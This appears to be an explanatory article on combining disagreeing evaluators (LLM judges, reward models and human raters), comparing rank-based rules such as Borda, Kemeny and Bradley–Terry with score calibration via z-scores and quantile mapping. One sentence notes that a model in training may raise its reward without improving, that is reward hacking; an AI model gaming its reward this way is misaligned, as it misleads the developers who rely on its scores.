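# Rank-based versus score-based aggregation of disagreeing evaluators

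## Why scores from different judges cannot simply be averaged

Rank-based and score-based aggregation are two ways of combining several judges' evaluations of the same items. A judge is any source of evaluations, such as a human rater, a reward model (a network that scores responses, mostly for training language models) or a large language model given an evaluation prompt, known as an LLM judge. An item can be a response, a summary, a whole system or anything else the judges evaluate. Rank-based rules keep only the order in which each judge puts the items, while score-based rules keep the numbers, so anyone using them has to work out whether one judge's 7 means the same as another's.

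This question now matters in practice because language models do much of the judging. *VoirDire* (2026) lists scoring open-ended answers, comparing assistants, filtering data and approximating human evaluation among their uses. A single LLM judge can be noisy, so developers often use a panel, a set of judges whose evaluations are combined by an aggregation rule. They can use the combined evaluations to rank systems, choose the best of several responses to a prompt, or train another model. *DARC* (2026) describes how to choose a response using several reward models at once. *PersonaArena* (2026) argues for a panel partly because a model trained on one judge's scores may pick up that judge's quirks.

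### What each judge outputs

Human raters and LLM judges usually give a rating on a fixed scale. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the language model to act as an impartial judge, write a short explanation and output a score from 1 to 10. That score doesn't show how the model spread its probability over the possible scores. *JudgeMoE* (2026) points out that two judges can both output 4 when one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other divides it among 3, 4 and 5.

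A reward model outputs a single unbounded number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of responses to give the response people preferred a higher reward. This training fits only the differences between rewards, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying all of a model's rewards by a positive number and adding a constant changes nothing of substance. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) therefore advises against comparing reward margins across models.

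Judges can also compare two items directly and report which is better, sometimes with a probability. This removes the score range, but some problems of comparability remain. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that averaging such probabilities across LLM judges treats the judges as equally reliable and applies the same calibration to all of them.

### Three judges and four responses

Suppose three judges evaluate four responses, P, Q, R and S, to the same prompt. Judge A is an LLM that scores from 1 to 10, judge B is a reward model, and judge C is a human who scores from 0 to 100.

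| Response | Judge A (1–10) | Judge B (reward) | Judge C (0–100) | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3.0 | 50 | 20.7 |
| Q | 4 | 0.0 | 95 | 33.0 |
| R | 3 | −0.5 | 80 | 27.5 |
| S | 2 | −1.0 | 65 | 22.0 |

A and B both give the order P, Q, R, S, while C puts P last. The raw means give Q, R, S, P, which is C's order, so A and B have no effect on the final ranking. C's scores span 45 points, A's span 7 and B's span 4, and a plain mean gives more weight to judges with wider ranges, even though nobody chose that weighting. If C had expressed the same opinion on a 0–10 scale (5, 9.5, 8 and 6.5), the means would be 5.7, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and P would come first.

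Let q_i be the latent (unobserved) quality that evaluations of item i are supposed to reflect, and let e_ij be judge j's deviation from it. If judge j reports a_j(q_i + e_ij) + b_j, the panel's mean for item i is ā·q_i + b̄ plus the average of the products a_j·e_ij. The constants b_j shift every item equally, so they cannot change the order. The units a_j multiply each judge's deviations. If there were no deviations, the mean would order the items correctly whatever the units, but when judges disagree, it tends to follow the ranking of the judge with the largest unit.

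Constant differences in leniency between judges leave the ranking of average scores unchanged only when every judge scores every item. If different judges score different items, an item assigned to a lenient judge gains an advantage. These differences also matter whenever someone compares a score with a fixed pass mark.

The same hidden weighting occurs in real panels, though over a smaller range. In a case study in *PersonaArena*, six LLM judges scored four systems. DeepSeek-R1's average scores ranged from 4.46 to 4.50, and GPT-4o's from 3.29 to 4.17. GPT-4o's range was about twenty times as wide, although both judges nominally used the same scale.

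### Ordinal scales, interval scales and miscalibration

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so any increasing function of the numbers works equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so the only permissible changes have the form x′ = ax + b (with a positive), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Taking a mean requires equal intervals, but a median can be used on an ordinal scale because the middle item stays in the middle under any increasing function.

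In the example, suppose C stays on the 0–10 scale and A gives 9, 8, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4, 3 and 2. A's order and highest and lowest scores are unchanged, but Q now overtakes P, with a mean of 5.8 against 5.7. The winner depends on the size of a gap between A's scores, which an ordinal scale does not define.

Researchers have long disputed whether this rules out averaging. Stevens thought that most scales used by psychologists were ordinal and that, strictly, their means should not be taken, but he conceded that doing so often "leads to fruitful results". Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, reports the standard objection to this restriction, which is that statistical procedures make assumptions about distributions, not scale types. He also distinguishes measurement that represents relations between objects from measurement used for prediction. A panel meant to predict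 which response people will prefer seems closer to the second kind. On that view, averaging scores that may be only ordinal is defensible if the scores are in comparable units and the mean predicts well.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, state the problem in its most general form. Each judge j has an unknown, strictly increasing function f_j, and gives an item of latent quality x the score f_j(x). This function is the judge's miscalibration. It may be simple, as when a lenient judge scores everything between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one scores everything between 0 and 0.4. It may also be irregular, so that one judge's 0.2 could match another's 0.1 while the first judge's 0.3 matches the second's 0.9. A single shift or stretch of one judge's scores is unlikely to correct irregular differences across the whole scale.

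In most panels that have been examined closely, some judges are more lenient than others. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), one of five LLM judges gave higher average scores than the other four on every dimension of the rubric. *RewardVerse* (2026) put the scores from six video reward models on a common 1–5 range and found that two models' scores clustered near the bottom and two models' scores near the top.

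The most thorough measurement is in Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), in which twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the most severe 189 points below, yet the judges' correlations with those human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. On four sets of English essays, the judges' average scores were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. The difference in severity was not always a constant shift. On two of the English sets, every judge was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters; on another, the pattern was mostly reversed.

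The function f_j also depends on the scale the judge is given. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges score the same items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, then converted the scores to a common range. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores match. If a judge merely rescaled one internal score, the correlation should be close to 1. It averaged 0.96 on a benchmark of moral choices but 0.74 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, where it was only 0.48 for one small model.

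Agreement between the LLM panel and twelve human raters was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), then 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). I would not read much into this ranking, since the comparison rests on 150 items and MT-Bench itself favoured 0–10.

 

*JudgeMoE* tested five score ranges over 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range came out strongest in at least one of them.

### Why judges disagree

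Miscalibration alone cannot explain why judges A, B and C disagree. An increasing function never changes the order of a judge's scores, so if the three differed only in how they used the scale, they would all rank P in the same place. Two other sources of disagreement remain even after rescaling. One is random error: the same judge may give the same response a different score the second time. The other is a real difference of view about what makes a response good.

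In Sunkavalli's study, every judge scored every essay three times, so the variance in scores can be roughly divided by source. Differences among the essays and their prompts accounted for about 60 percent, the judges' general severity for 16.7 percent, judge-specific reactions to particular essays for 14.3 percent, and variation between repeats for 7.8 percent. A judge that compresses the scale also adds to the 14.3 percent, so not all of it reflects different views of the essays.

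The variance in scores divides differently in other panels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small GPT models 50 times on each of 29 questions and attributed 44.7 percent of the variance to random error. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three LLM judges as between repeated runs of one judge. Such shares depend on how much the items differ in quality, so they do not carry over from one task to another. The share due to random error limits how much repetition can help, because running one judge many times averages out that error but does not change the judge's severity or opinions.

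Differences in leniency between human experts can matter very little. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether a medical response met a criterion, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physician's general leniency explained 2.4 percent of the variance, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. They interpret the remaining 81.8 percent as case-by-case differences between physicians plus inconsistency within each physician. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder must also include real differences in quality between responses.

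Separating error from opinion requires further assumptions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) assumes that each rater has a stable set of ratings they would defend for an item, that raters sometimes report a rating outside that set by mistake, and that error rates are the same for all raters.

More data would not remove the need for such assumptions. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that LLM judges score without any correct answers to check against. If a judge makes the same pattern of mistakes with every system, and does not tend to give better answers lower scores, two-level scores (right or wrong) are enough to recover the true ranking. With three or more levels, even unlimited scores cannot determine the true order of some systems, because different patterns of mistakes fit the same scores and imply opposite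 orders. Systems with very different scores may still be easy to separate. Averaging avoids this problem by assuming that the judges' scores are unbiased, which is hard to believe given Sunkavalli's 219-point spread.

### Spearman correlation

To test an aggregation rule, researchers compare its ranking with a reference ranking, often from human raters, and much of the evidence takes the form of a Spearman correlation. One replaces the scores on each side by ranks and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item. For n items without ties, the formula in PsyTeachR's *Spearman Correlation* is

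ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, with tied items each given the average of the ranks they span. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

A and B have a Spearman correlation of 1. A and C rank P three places apart and each of the others one place apart, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The Pearson correlation of A's and C's scores is lower, about −0.58, because it includes the large margin by which A prefers P.

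Spearman correlation cannot detect severity, because a judge could take 200 points off every essay and keep the same ρ. Stevens also cautioned that the coefficient treats successive ranks as equally far apart, and so assumes an interval scale even though it uses only ranks. When used to evaluate a score-based rule, it also ignores the score gaps the rule preserves unless they change the final order.

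### Where the positions part

Choosing among P, Q, R and S requires deciding what information in the three judges' scores to trust. If only the order of each judge's scores is trustworthy, one can count only places or wins, as the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model do. Judge A's five-point preference for P over Q then counts for no more than its one-point preference for Q over R. Wang and Shah argue that scores contain usable information beyond their order, even when the functions f_j are entirely unknown. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) raises a different objection, that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding the ranks across judges. The alternative to using ranks is calibration, which maps each judge's scores to a common scale, in the simplest case by converting them to z-scores.

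Both approaches can still give a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. C may be unreliable, or may be the only judge who noticed that P is wrong. Some methods try to estimate which from the pattern of agreement among the judges, which here favours A and B. But A and B may both derive from language models with the same bias toward, say, long and confident answers, in which case P's two first places are one mistake counted twice. *VoirDire* warns that aggregation may reinforce a bias that the judges share, and on this view the choice between ranks and scores is secondary.

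The disagreement is therefore about how much information the gaps between scores hold and whether a panel's scores can reveal a bad judgment. It also matters who benefits from the result, since a model in training may raise its reward without improving (reward hacking), and judges or contestants may learn to exploit whichever rule is used.

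## The case for using only the order

The argument for using ranks is that miscalibration, however irregular, does not change the order of a judge's scores. An analyst can therefore use that order without estimating the function f_j or assuming that it is linear.

Conversely, a rule that is immune to every increasing distortion of a judge's scores can use only their order. Judge A's two sets of scores considered earlier, 9, 4, 3, 2 and 9, 8, 3, 2, are in the same order, so some increasing function turns the first into the second (plotting one set against the other and joining the points gives such a function). The rule must therefore give the same result for both sets, unlike the mean. The same reasoning applies to any two sets of scores in the same order.

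*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) applied this reasoning to film recommendations. Its algorithm, RankBoost, predicts how one viewer would order a set of films from the ratings of other viewers, who "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences". RankBoost picks another viewer and one film, then separates the films that viewer prefers to the chosen one from the rest. It learns a weighted combination of many such splits, none of which depends on the size of a rating. RankBoost beat methods based on regression and on finding similar viewers, but its use of ranks was not the only difference, so this is weak evidence for discarding the numbers. It also learns its weights from films that the target viewer has already ordered. A panel usually has no such reference and needs a fixed rule.

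Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, make the same case for benchmarks of language systems, where tasks or metrics take the place of judges. Some metrics have no upper limit, so they have no natural range for rescaling. In one of their examples, three systems are scored on six tasks, and lower is better. On one task the scores are 10, 13 and 15, and on the other five they never exceed 5. The system that scores 10 on that task has the best mean, but it comes last on three of the six tasks, and adding up ranks puts it last overall.

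They also simulated 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some tasks. Depending on how far apart the systems were in quality, the mean produced a badly wrong ranking after they had reversed two, three or five tasks, while their best rank-based method did so only after ten or eleven. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. Neighbouring systems were a full unit apart on the reversed tasks and usually closer on the others, so the reversed tasks also had a wider scale. Putting all tasks on a common scale would have reduced the mean's disadvantage.

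When each judge has scored only a few items, an estimate of that judge's scale will be mostly noise, which is a practical reason to avoid rescaling. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful". They say there is a widespread view in research on crowdsourced ratings that only the order is usable unless one makes assumptions about the judges, but they dispute it.

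### Borda count and win rates

Without the scores, the panel has three orders to combine. Judges A and B both rank the items P, Q, R, S, and judge C ranks them Q, R, S, P. The Borda count gives an item one point for each item that a judge ranks below it. A and B each give 3 points to P, 2 to Q, 1 to R and none to S. C gives 3 to Q, 2 to R, 1 to S and none to P.

Counting how many judges prefer an item to each of the others, then adding those counts, gives the same totals. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023), which adapts the Borda count to benchmarks with missing scores, describes both methods. Each row of the table shows how many judges prefer that response to each of the others.

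| Response | over P | over Q | over R | over S | Borda count | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Q | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.78 |
| R | 1 | 0 | – | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.11 |

The win rate is the Borda count divided by the number of comparisons each response takes part in, which is nine here (three opponents for each of three judges). When every judge ranks every item, the two measures give the same ranking.

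Q wins because no judge ranks it lower than second. A and B both rank P first, which gives P a combined two-point lead over Q, but C ranks P last, three points behind Q. C therefore decides the winner, as it did under the raw mean, but now because of where it ranks P and not because its scale runs to 100.

### Kemeny's rule

Adding up places treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Colombo and colleagues object to this on principle, since an order is not a number and the average of several orders has no obvious meaning. They prefer Kemeny's rule, which selects the order with the smallest total distance from the judges' orders. The distance between two orders is the number of pairs that they rank in opposite ways (the Kendall distance).

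The order P, Q, R, S matches A and B exactly and disagrees with C on the three pairs that involve P, so its total is 3. The Borda order, Q, P, R, S, disagrees with A and B on one pair each and with C on two, so its total is 4. C's order has a total of 6. No other order has a total below 3, so P comes first. In the table, two of the three judges prefer P to each of the other responses, which makes P a Condorcet winner, an item that beats every other by a majority. Kemeny's rule always puts such an item first.

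Colombo and colleagues cite a theorem by Young and Levenglick showing that Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats all items alike, puts a Condorcet winner first, and is consistent, meaning that if two halves of a panel separately arrive at the same order, so does the whole panel. There is also a statistical argument for the rule. If each judge's order is a noisy copy of one true order, and a copy becomes less likely by a constant factor with every pair it reverses, Kemeny's order is the most probable true order.

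The drawback of Kemeny's rule is that finding its order is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of items grows. Colombo and colleagues therefore use the Borda count, which gives an order whose total distance is at most five times the minimum. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defends the same substitution, calling Borda a very good approximation. In the example, the Borda and Kemeny orders differ by only one pair, but that pair decides the winner. There is little reason to approximate for small candidate sets, because a computer can check all 24 possible orders of four responses, or all 3.6 million or so orders of ten. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) uses Kemeny's rule directly to pick the best model for reading medical reports, with each metric or use case as a voter.

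### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model treats wins as noisy evidence of latent quality. It gives each item i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

Pr(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If β_i is the logarithm of π_i, the log-odds that i beats j are β_i − β_j, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out. Adding a constant to every β therefore doesn't change the log-odds. Developers often train reward models with this formula.

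To fit the model, one chooses the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Let W_ij be the number of times i beat j, and n_ij the number of times the two met. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β_i to zero gives

Σ_j W_ij = Σ_j n_ij · π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The left side is the number of wins item i had, and the right side is the number the model expects. Suppose every pair met equally often. The stronger of two items is more likely than the weaker one to beat any third item, and is also favored to beat the weaker one, so the right side is larger for the stronger item. Ranking items by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda order. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this result, taken from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), and warns that it may fail when some pairs meet more often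 than others.

In the example, each of the three judges compares every pair once, so Q comes first again. The fitted strengths give Q a 61 percent chance of beating P, even though P won two of their three comparisons. The model gives each response only one number, and Q's number must also account for its six wins out of six against R and S, each of which beat P once. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) criticises the public leaderboard LMArena, which ranks models from users' votes on pairs of answers, for assuming that the chance of one model beating another does not depend on who is asking. If C has different standards from A and B, no single strength describes what the panel thinks of P. Some extensions of the model also give each judge its own reliability.

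When every pair meets equally often, counting wins is simpler than fitting a Bradley-Terry model and gives the same order. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) calls counting wins a strong norm in balanced sports tournaments. The model is more useful when the comparisons are uneven, because it discounts the wins of a response that has a high win rate from meeting only weak opponents.

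*Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the condition for finite Bradley-Terry estimates: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten one in the other. The full panel meets this condition because C ranks S above P. Without C, P would never lose, and its estimated strength would grow without limit. A common remedy is to penalize extreme strengths.

### Disagreement among the rank rules

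Respected rank-based rules can choose different winners even with only three judges and four responses. Copeland's rule counts how many opponents an item beats by a majority, and elects P. Nanson's rule, one of many that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes, removes every item whose Borda count is below the average and then counts again. The average here is 4.5, so R and S are removed, and P wins by beating Q 2 to 1. Discarding the scores therefore replaces one arbitrary weighting with another, introduced by the choice of rule. This supports the objection that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* raises to adding ranks.

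Colombo and colleagues' results show that Borda's output can depend heavily on how the rankings are combined. For datasets with a score for each text, they used Borda in two ways. The first pooled the rankings from all texts and metrics at once, and the second found a ranking for each metric and then combined those. They compared the results with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two orders agree on minus the share they disagree on. Across nine datasets, τ between the two versions ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, so their rankings had little in common. The second version was generally closer to the plain mean than to the first version. But on three benchmarks with one score per task, Borda and the mean agreed closely (τ between 0.82 and 0.92) and always ranked the same system first.

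They recommend the two-step version, partly because rank-based results changed less than mean-based ones when they dropped tasks. But they compared each method with its own result on all the tasks, which measures stability rather than correctness.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 rank one another's answers. They combined the six rankings for each question under several rules and compared the results with the models' order on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), which reflects human preferences. On their general question set, Kemeny's rule had the highest average Pearson correlation (0.37), followed by Copeland's (0.34), Dodgson's (0.31) and Borda (0.30). The best single judge reached 0.31. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, had a correlation of −0.15, lower than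 any single judge's.

Gao and colleagues chose Kemeny's rule because of this and similar results on other question sets. Its lead over Borda is small compared with the variation between questions, which had a standard deviation above 0.5. Dodgson's rule did slightly better than Kemeny's on Kendall's τ. The Arena order also ranks models overall, and a model that is better overall can still give the worse answer to a particular question. The experiment is good evidence against instant-runoff voting, but it does not settle the choice between Kemeny and Borda.

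Supporters of ranks can reply that the rules differ because they serve different aims. If the aim is to pick the response that most judges would choose, P is the right answer. Someone who wants to avoid a response that any judge finds very poor has reason to prefer Q. When the judges largely agree, the rules tend to pick the same response. Score-based methods also require a choice, such as between the mean and the median.

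### Dependence on the candidate set

If R and S both drop out, P gets two points and Q gets one, so Borda elects P, even though no judge has changed its ranking of P relative to Q. If only R or only S drops out, P and Q tie at four points each.

More generally, suppose there are k responses that every judge ranks below Q, but that C ranks above P. P then scores 2(k + 1) points and Q scores 3k + 1, so Q wins when k is at least 2. Two mediocre responses are therefore enough to change which of the good ones comes first, and contestants can exploit this. The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem because it orders the responses by the same totals.

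*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such reversals in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. It ranks the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, then adds one more model. On 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one choice of added model reversed the order of two of the original 15. On world history, adding a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 pushed Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The added model was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

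The number of responses ranked between two others is a poor guide to the size of the gap between them. The argument for using it is that C puts two responses between Q and P, which suggests that it sees a large difference, while A and B put none between P and Q. But A's largest gap, five points, is the one between P and Q, and it contains no other response only because nobody submitted one of that quality.

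A more cautious reply is to use Borda counts and win rates only within a fixed candidate set. A win rate of 0.78 against P, R and S is hard to compare with a win rate from another set. If the set keeps changing, majority comparisons are safer, because the result for P against Q is 2 to 1 whichever other candidates are included.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond any particular rule. He considered rules that turn several people's orders into one, and rejected the use of anything more than orders, because "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. This is close to the argument about judges' scales. Restated for a panel, the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) are:

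- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of orders the judges might submit.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking of all the items, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every judge ranks one item above another, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no judge whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the other judges submit.
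- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the result orders two items depends only on how each judge orders those two.

With at least two judges and three items, no rule meets all five conditions.

Borda fails the last condition. Suppose C moves P from last place to second, just behind Q. Every judge still has the same preference between P and Q, but P now has 8 points to Q's 7. Strictly, Arrow's condition covers changes like this, where the items stay fixed, and not the addition of new items. Borda is sensitive to both because it counts the items ranked between P and Q.

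Deciding each pair by majority satisfies independence but can fail to produce a ranking. If three judges submit the orders P > Q > R, Q > R > P, and R > P > Q, then majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Kemeny's rule avoids the cycle by overruling at least one of these majorities. The other items can affect which majority it overrules, so it fails independence.

How damaging this is depends on which condition one is willing to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that independence has had surprisingly little defence. It also reports Gerry Mackie's objection that the condition excludes information about options that are relevant in the ordinary sense, such as a third candidate on the ballot. Someone who accepts this objection can keep using Borda. Moving to scores is another way out, but only if the scores are comparable across judges, which is the assumption ranks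 were meant to avoid.

For a panel, the unrestricted domain seems the easiest condition to give up, because judges who are trying to assess the same quality are unlikely to submit every possible combination of orders. A well-known restriction is single-peakedness, which means that the items can be lined up so that each judge has a favourite and likes items less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of judges is also odd, majority comparisons never form a cycle, and majority rule meets Arrow's other conditions. The majority order is then also the Kemeny order, because it disagrees with the judges on as few pairs as possible.

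Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real evaluations have this kind of structure, again with metrics as the judges. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority comparisons gave a proper ranking, with no cycle, 94 percent of the time, against 67 percent for random orders. A search still found at least one cycle on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. On formal logic, for example, majorities of three metrics preferred GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

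Three accuracy metrics always gave a proper ranking, while one accuracy metric with two efficiency metrics did so 81 percent of the time. Judges who share a rubric are presumably more like the three accuracy metrics, and judges who each assess a different criterion are more like the mixed set. The perfect result probably overstates how well real panels would do, because the accuracy metrics were minor variants of one another.

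If a cycle appears, one can still report part of an order. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one item beats all the others and, if none does, shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. On 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, majority comparisons gave a full ranking on 40 and a clear winner on 21 more. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of items.

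Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, leave out disputed items instead. To build reference rankings for a benchmark of reward models, they had four LLM judges evaluate each set of responses. They then looked for the longest run of responses, taken from one judge's ranking, in which a fixed number of judges (three of the four, for instance) supported every pairwise preference. Two human annotators checked each result and agreed with each other on its validity 89 percent of the time. In the example, requiring all three judges to agree would give the ranking Q, R, S and omit P. That describes the panel's opinion fairly but is of little use to someone who has to choose between P and Q.

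### Ties

Ties are common with LLM judges, because a judge that gives six responses whole-number scores from 1 to 5 must give at least two the same score. Breaking a tie at random or alphabetically adds a preference the judge did not express. Borda usually gives each tied item half a point for the comparison instead. The standard Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, but Davidson's extension adds a parameter for them. RankBoost accepts ties and lets a judge abstain on an item.

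A single tie can change the result in a small panel. If A gave P and Q the same score, the judges would be evenly split, with B for P and C for Q. Under Kemeny's rule, P would then share first place with Q instead of winning outright, while Borda would put Q further ahead, by 7.5 to 5.5.

One can ask judges to rank the items directly, as Gao and colleagues did, but a judge that sees no difference between two responses must order them arbitrarily. Tied scores are also hard to interpret. Judge A may consider P and Q equally good, or may slightly prefer one but have had no number between 8 and 9 to show it.

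### Whether any of the items is good

An order contains no information about absolute quality. The three judges would submit the same rankings if all four responses were excellent or if all four were dangerously wrong, and every rule described here would still produce a winner. Ranks alone are therefore unsuitable for deciding whether to release a system or show an answer to a user. Training that uses win rates as rewards has the same problem, since the best of several bad responses still receives a high reward.

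The simplest remedy is to add a reference response that is just acceptable and see which items a majority of judges rank above it. This uses only the judges' orders, so differences in scale still don't matter, but someone has to choose the reference, and adding it changes the other items' Borda counts. Another option is Majority Judgment, in which judges give each item a grade such as "poor" or "good" and items are ranked by their median grade. This method assumes nothing about the distance between grades, but "good" has to mean the same thing to every judge, so a panel with one very lenient judge and one very severe one would have to calibrate their grades first.

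## The case for calibrating the scores

Majority Judgment needs grades that mean the same thing to every judge. Calibration is meant to make this true of scores in general, so that a panel can average them and still use the gaps between them.

### Why the gaps might matter

Scores contain errors, and an error is less likely to reverse a large difference than a small one. Suppose each of judge A's scores contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. A will put two responses in the wrong order 24 percent of the time if the true gap between them is one point, but only about once in 5,000 comparisons if it is five points. A's preference for P over Q is therefore much stronger evidence than its preference for Q over R.

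Even very small gaps can be informative. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of using the probabilities that four LLM judges assigned to each possible verdict. The usual method takes the most likely verdict, and the alternative takes the probability-weighted mean. The mean agreed with the reference preferences more often in 92 of 120 cases.

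Much of the difference came from ties. When judges scored responses from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17 percent of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and a small Llama model's were tied on 35 percent. On these tied pairs, the mean was right 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama. With a 99-point scale, GPT-4o still tied on 20 percent of pairs and Llama on 24 percent.

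This is good evidence that a judge's small preferences tend to be correct. It is weaker evidence for averaging scores across judges, which also requires score gaps to be comparable between judges.

### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

The simplest calibration subtracts each judge's mean score m_j from all of that judge's scores. This removes differences in leniency (the constants b_j), provided the judges scored items of equal average quality. In the example, every judge scored every response, so the subtraction doesn't change the result, and C's wide scale still determines it.

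A z-score also divides by the judge's standard deviation d_j:

z_ij = (s_ij − m_j) / d_j,

where s_ij is judge j's score for item i. As *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, explains, the result is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the rater's mean. Using the population standard deviation, the example gives these z-scores:

| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
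|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.671 | 1.687 | −1.342 | 0.672 |
| Q | −0.186 | −0.241 | 1.342 | 0.305 |
| R | −0.557 | −0.562 | 0.447 | −0.224 |
| S | −0.928 | −0.884 | −0.447 | −0.753 |

P now wins, whereas Q won under both Borda and the raw mean. A and B each score P almost two standard deviations above Q. Together they outweigh C, which scores Q 2.7 standard deviations above P.

The result depends on A's gap being real. If A had given 9, 8, 3 and 2, the mean z-scores would be 0.499 for P and 0.641 for Q, and Q would win. People who trust A's numbers will see this change as a response to evidence, while others will see it as arbitrary. A judge may also exaggerate a gap on purpose.

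Z-scores correct any miscalibration of the linear form a_j(q_i + e_ij) + b_j, because a_j and b_j cancel. They do not correct for a judge who compresses only the top of the scale, as the LLM judges did on two of Sunkavalli's sets of English essays.

They also treat all variation in a judge's scores as equally meaningful. If σ² is the variance of true quality and τ_j² the variance of judge j's errors, dividing by d_j scales the part of that judge's scores that reflects true quality by 1/√(σ² + τ_j²). A judge whose errors vary as much as quality does still gets 71 percent of the weight of a judge who makes no errors. In the *PersonaArena* case study, standardising the judges' averages would stretch DeepSeek-R1's very narrow range to roughly the width of GPT-4o's. If the differences within that range are mostly noise, that noise would then get full weight in the panel's result.

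Another weakness is that d_j depends on the candidate set. Adding a fifth response, T, that every judge ranks last (A gives it 1, B gives it −20 and C gives it 40) raises B's standard deviation from 1.6 to 8.3. This shrinks B's preference for P over Q from 1.9 standard deviations to 0.4, and Q then wins by 0.66 to 0.62. Borda avoids this particular problem because an item that every judge ranks last gives all the others the same number of extra points.

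One remedy is to estimate m_j and d_j from a large, fixed pool of items and then apply them to each new candidate set. LLM judges and reward models can score thousands of items cheaply, so this is easier with them than with human raters. *ELQA* did something similar on a small scale by standardising each rater's scores across all questions. It notes that these z-scores do not directly measure how a rater ranked the answers to any one question.

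### Mapping to quantiles

Quantile mapping does not require a judge's scale to be linear. Let F_j(s) be the share of judge j's scores that are at or below s. The method replaces s with G⁻¹(F_j(s)), the value at the same percentile of a reference distribution G. Scores at judge A's and judge C's 80th percentiles therefore become the same number.

Quantile mapping corrects every increasing f_j, however irregular, if each judge has scored a large random sample from the same pool of items, because an increasing function leaves an item's percentile unchanged. It assumes that the judges' samples have the same distribution of quality, which is a stronger assumption than equal means. If one judge happened to receive better items, quantile mapping scores those items too low.

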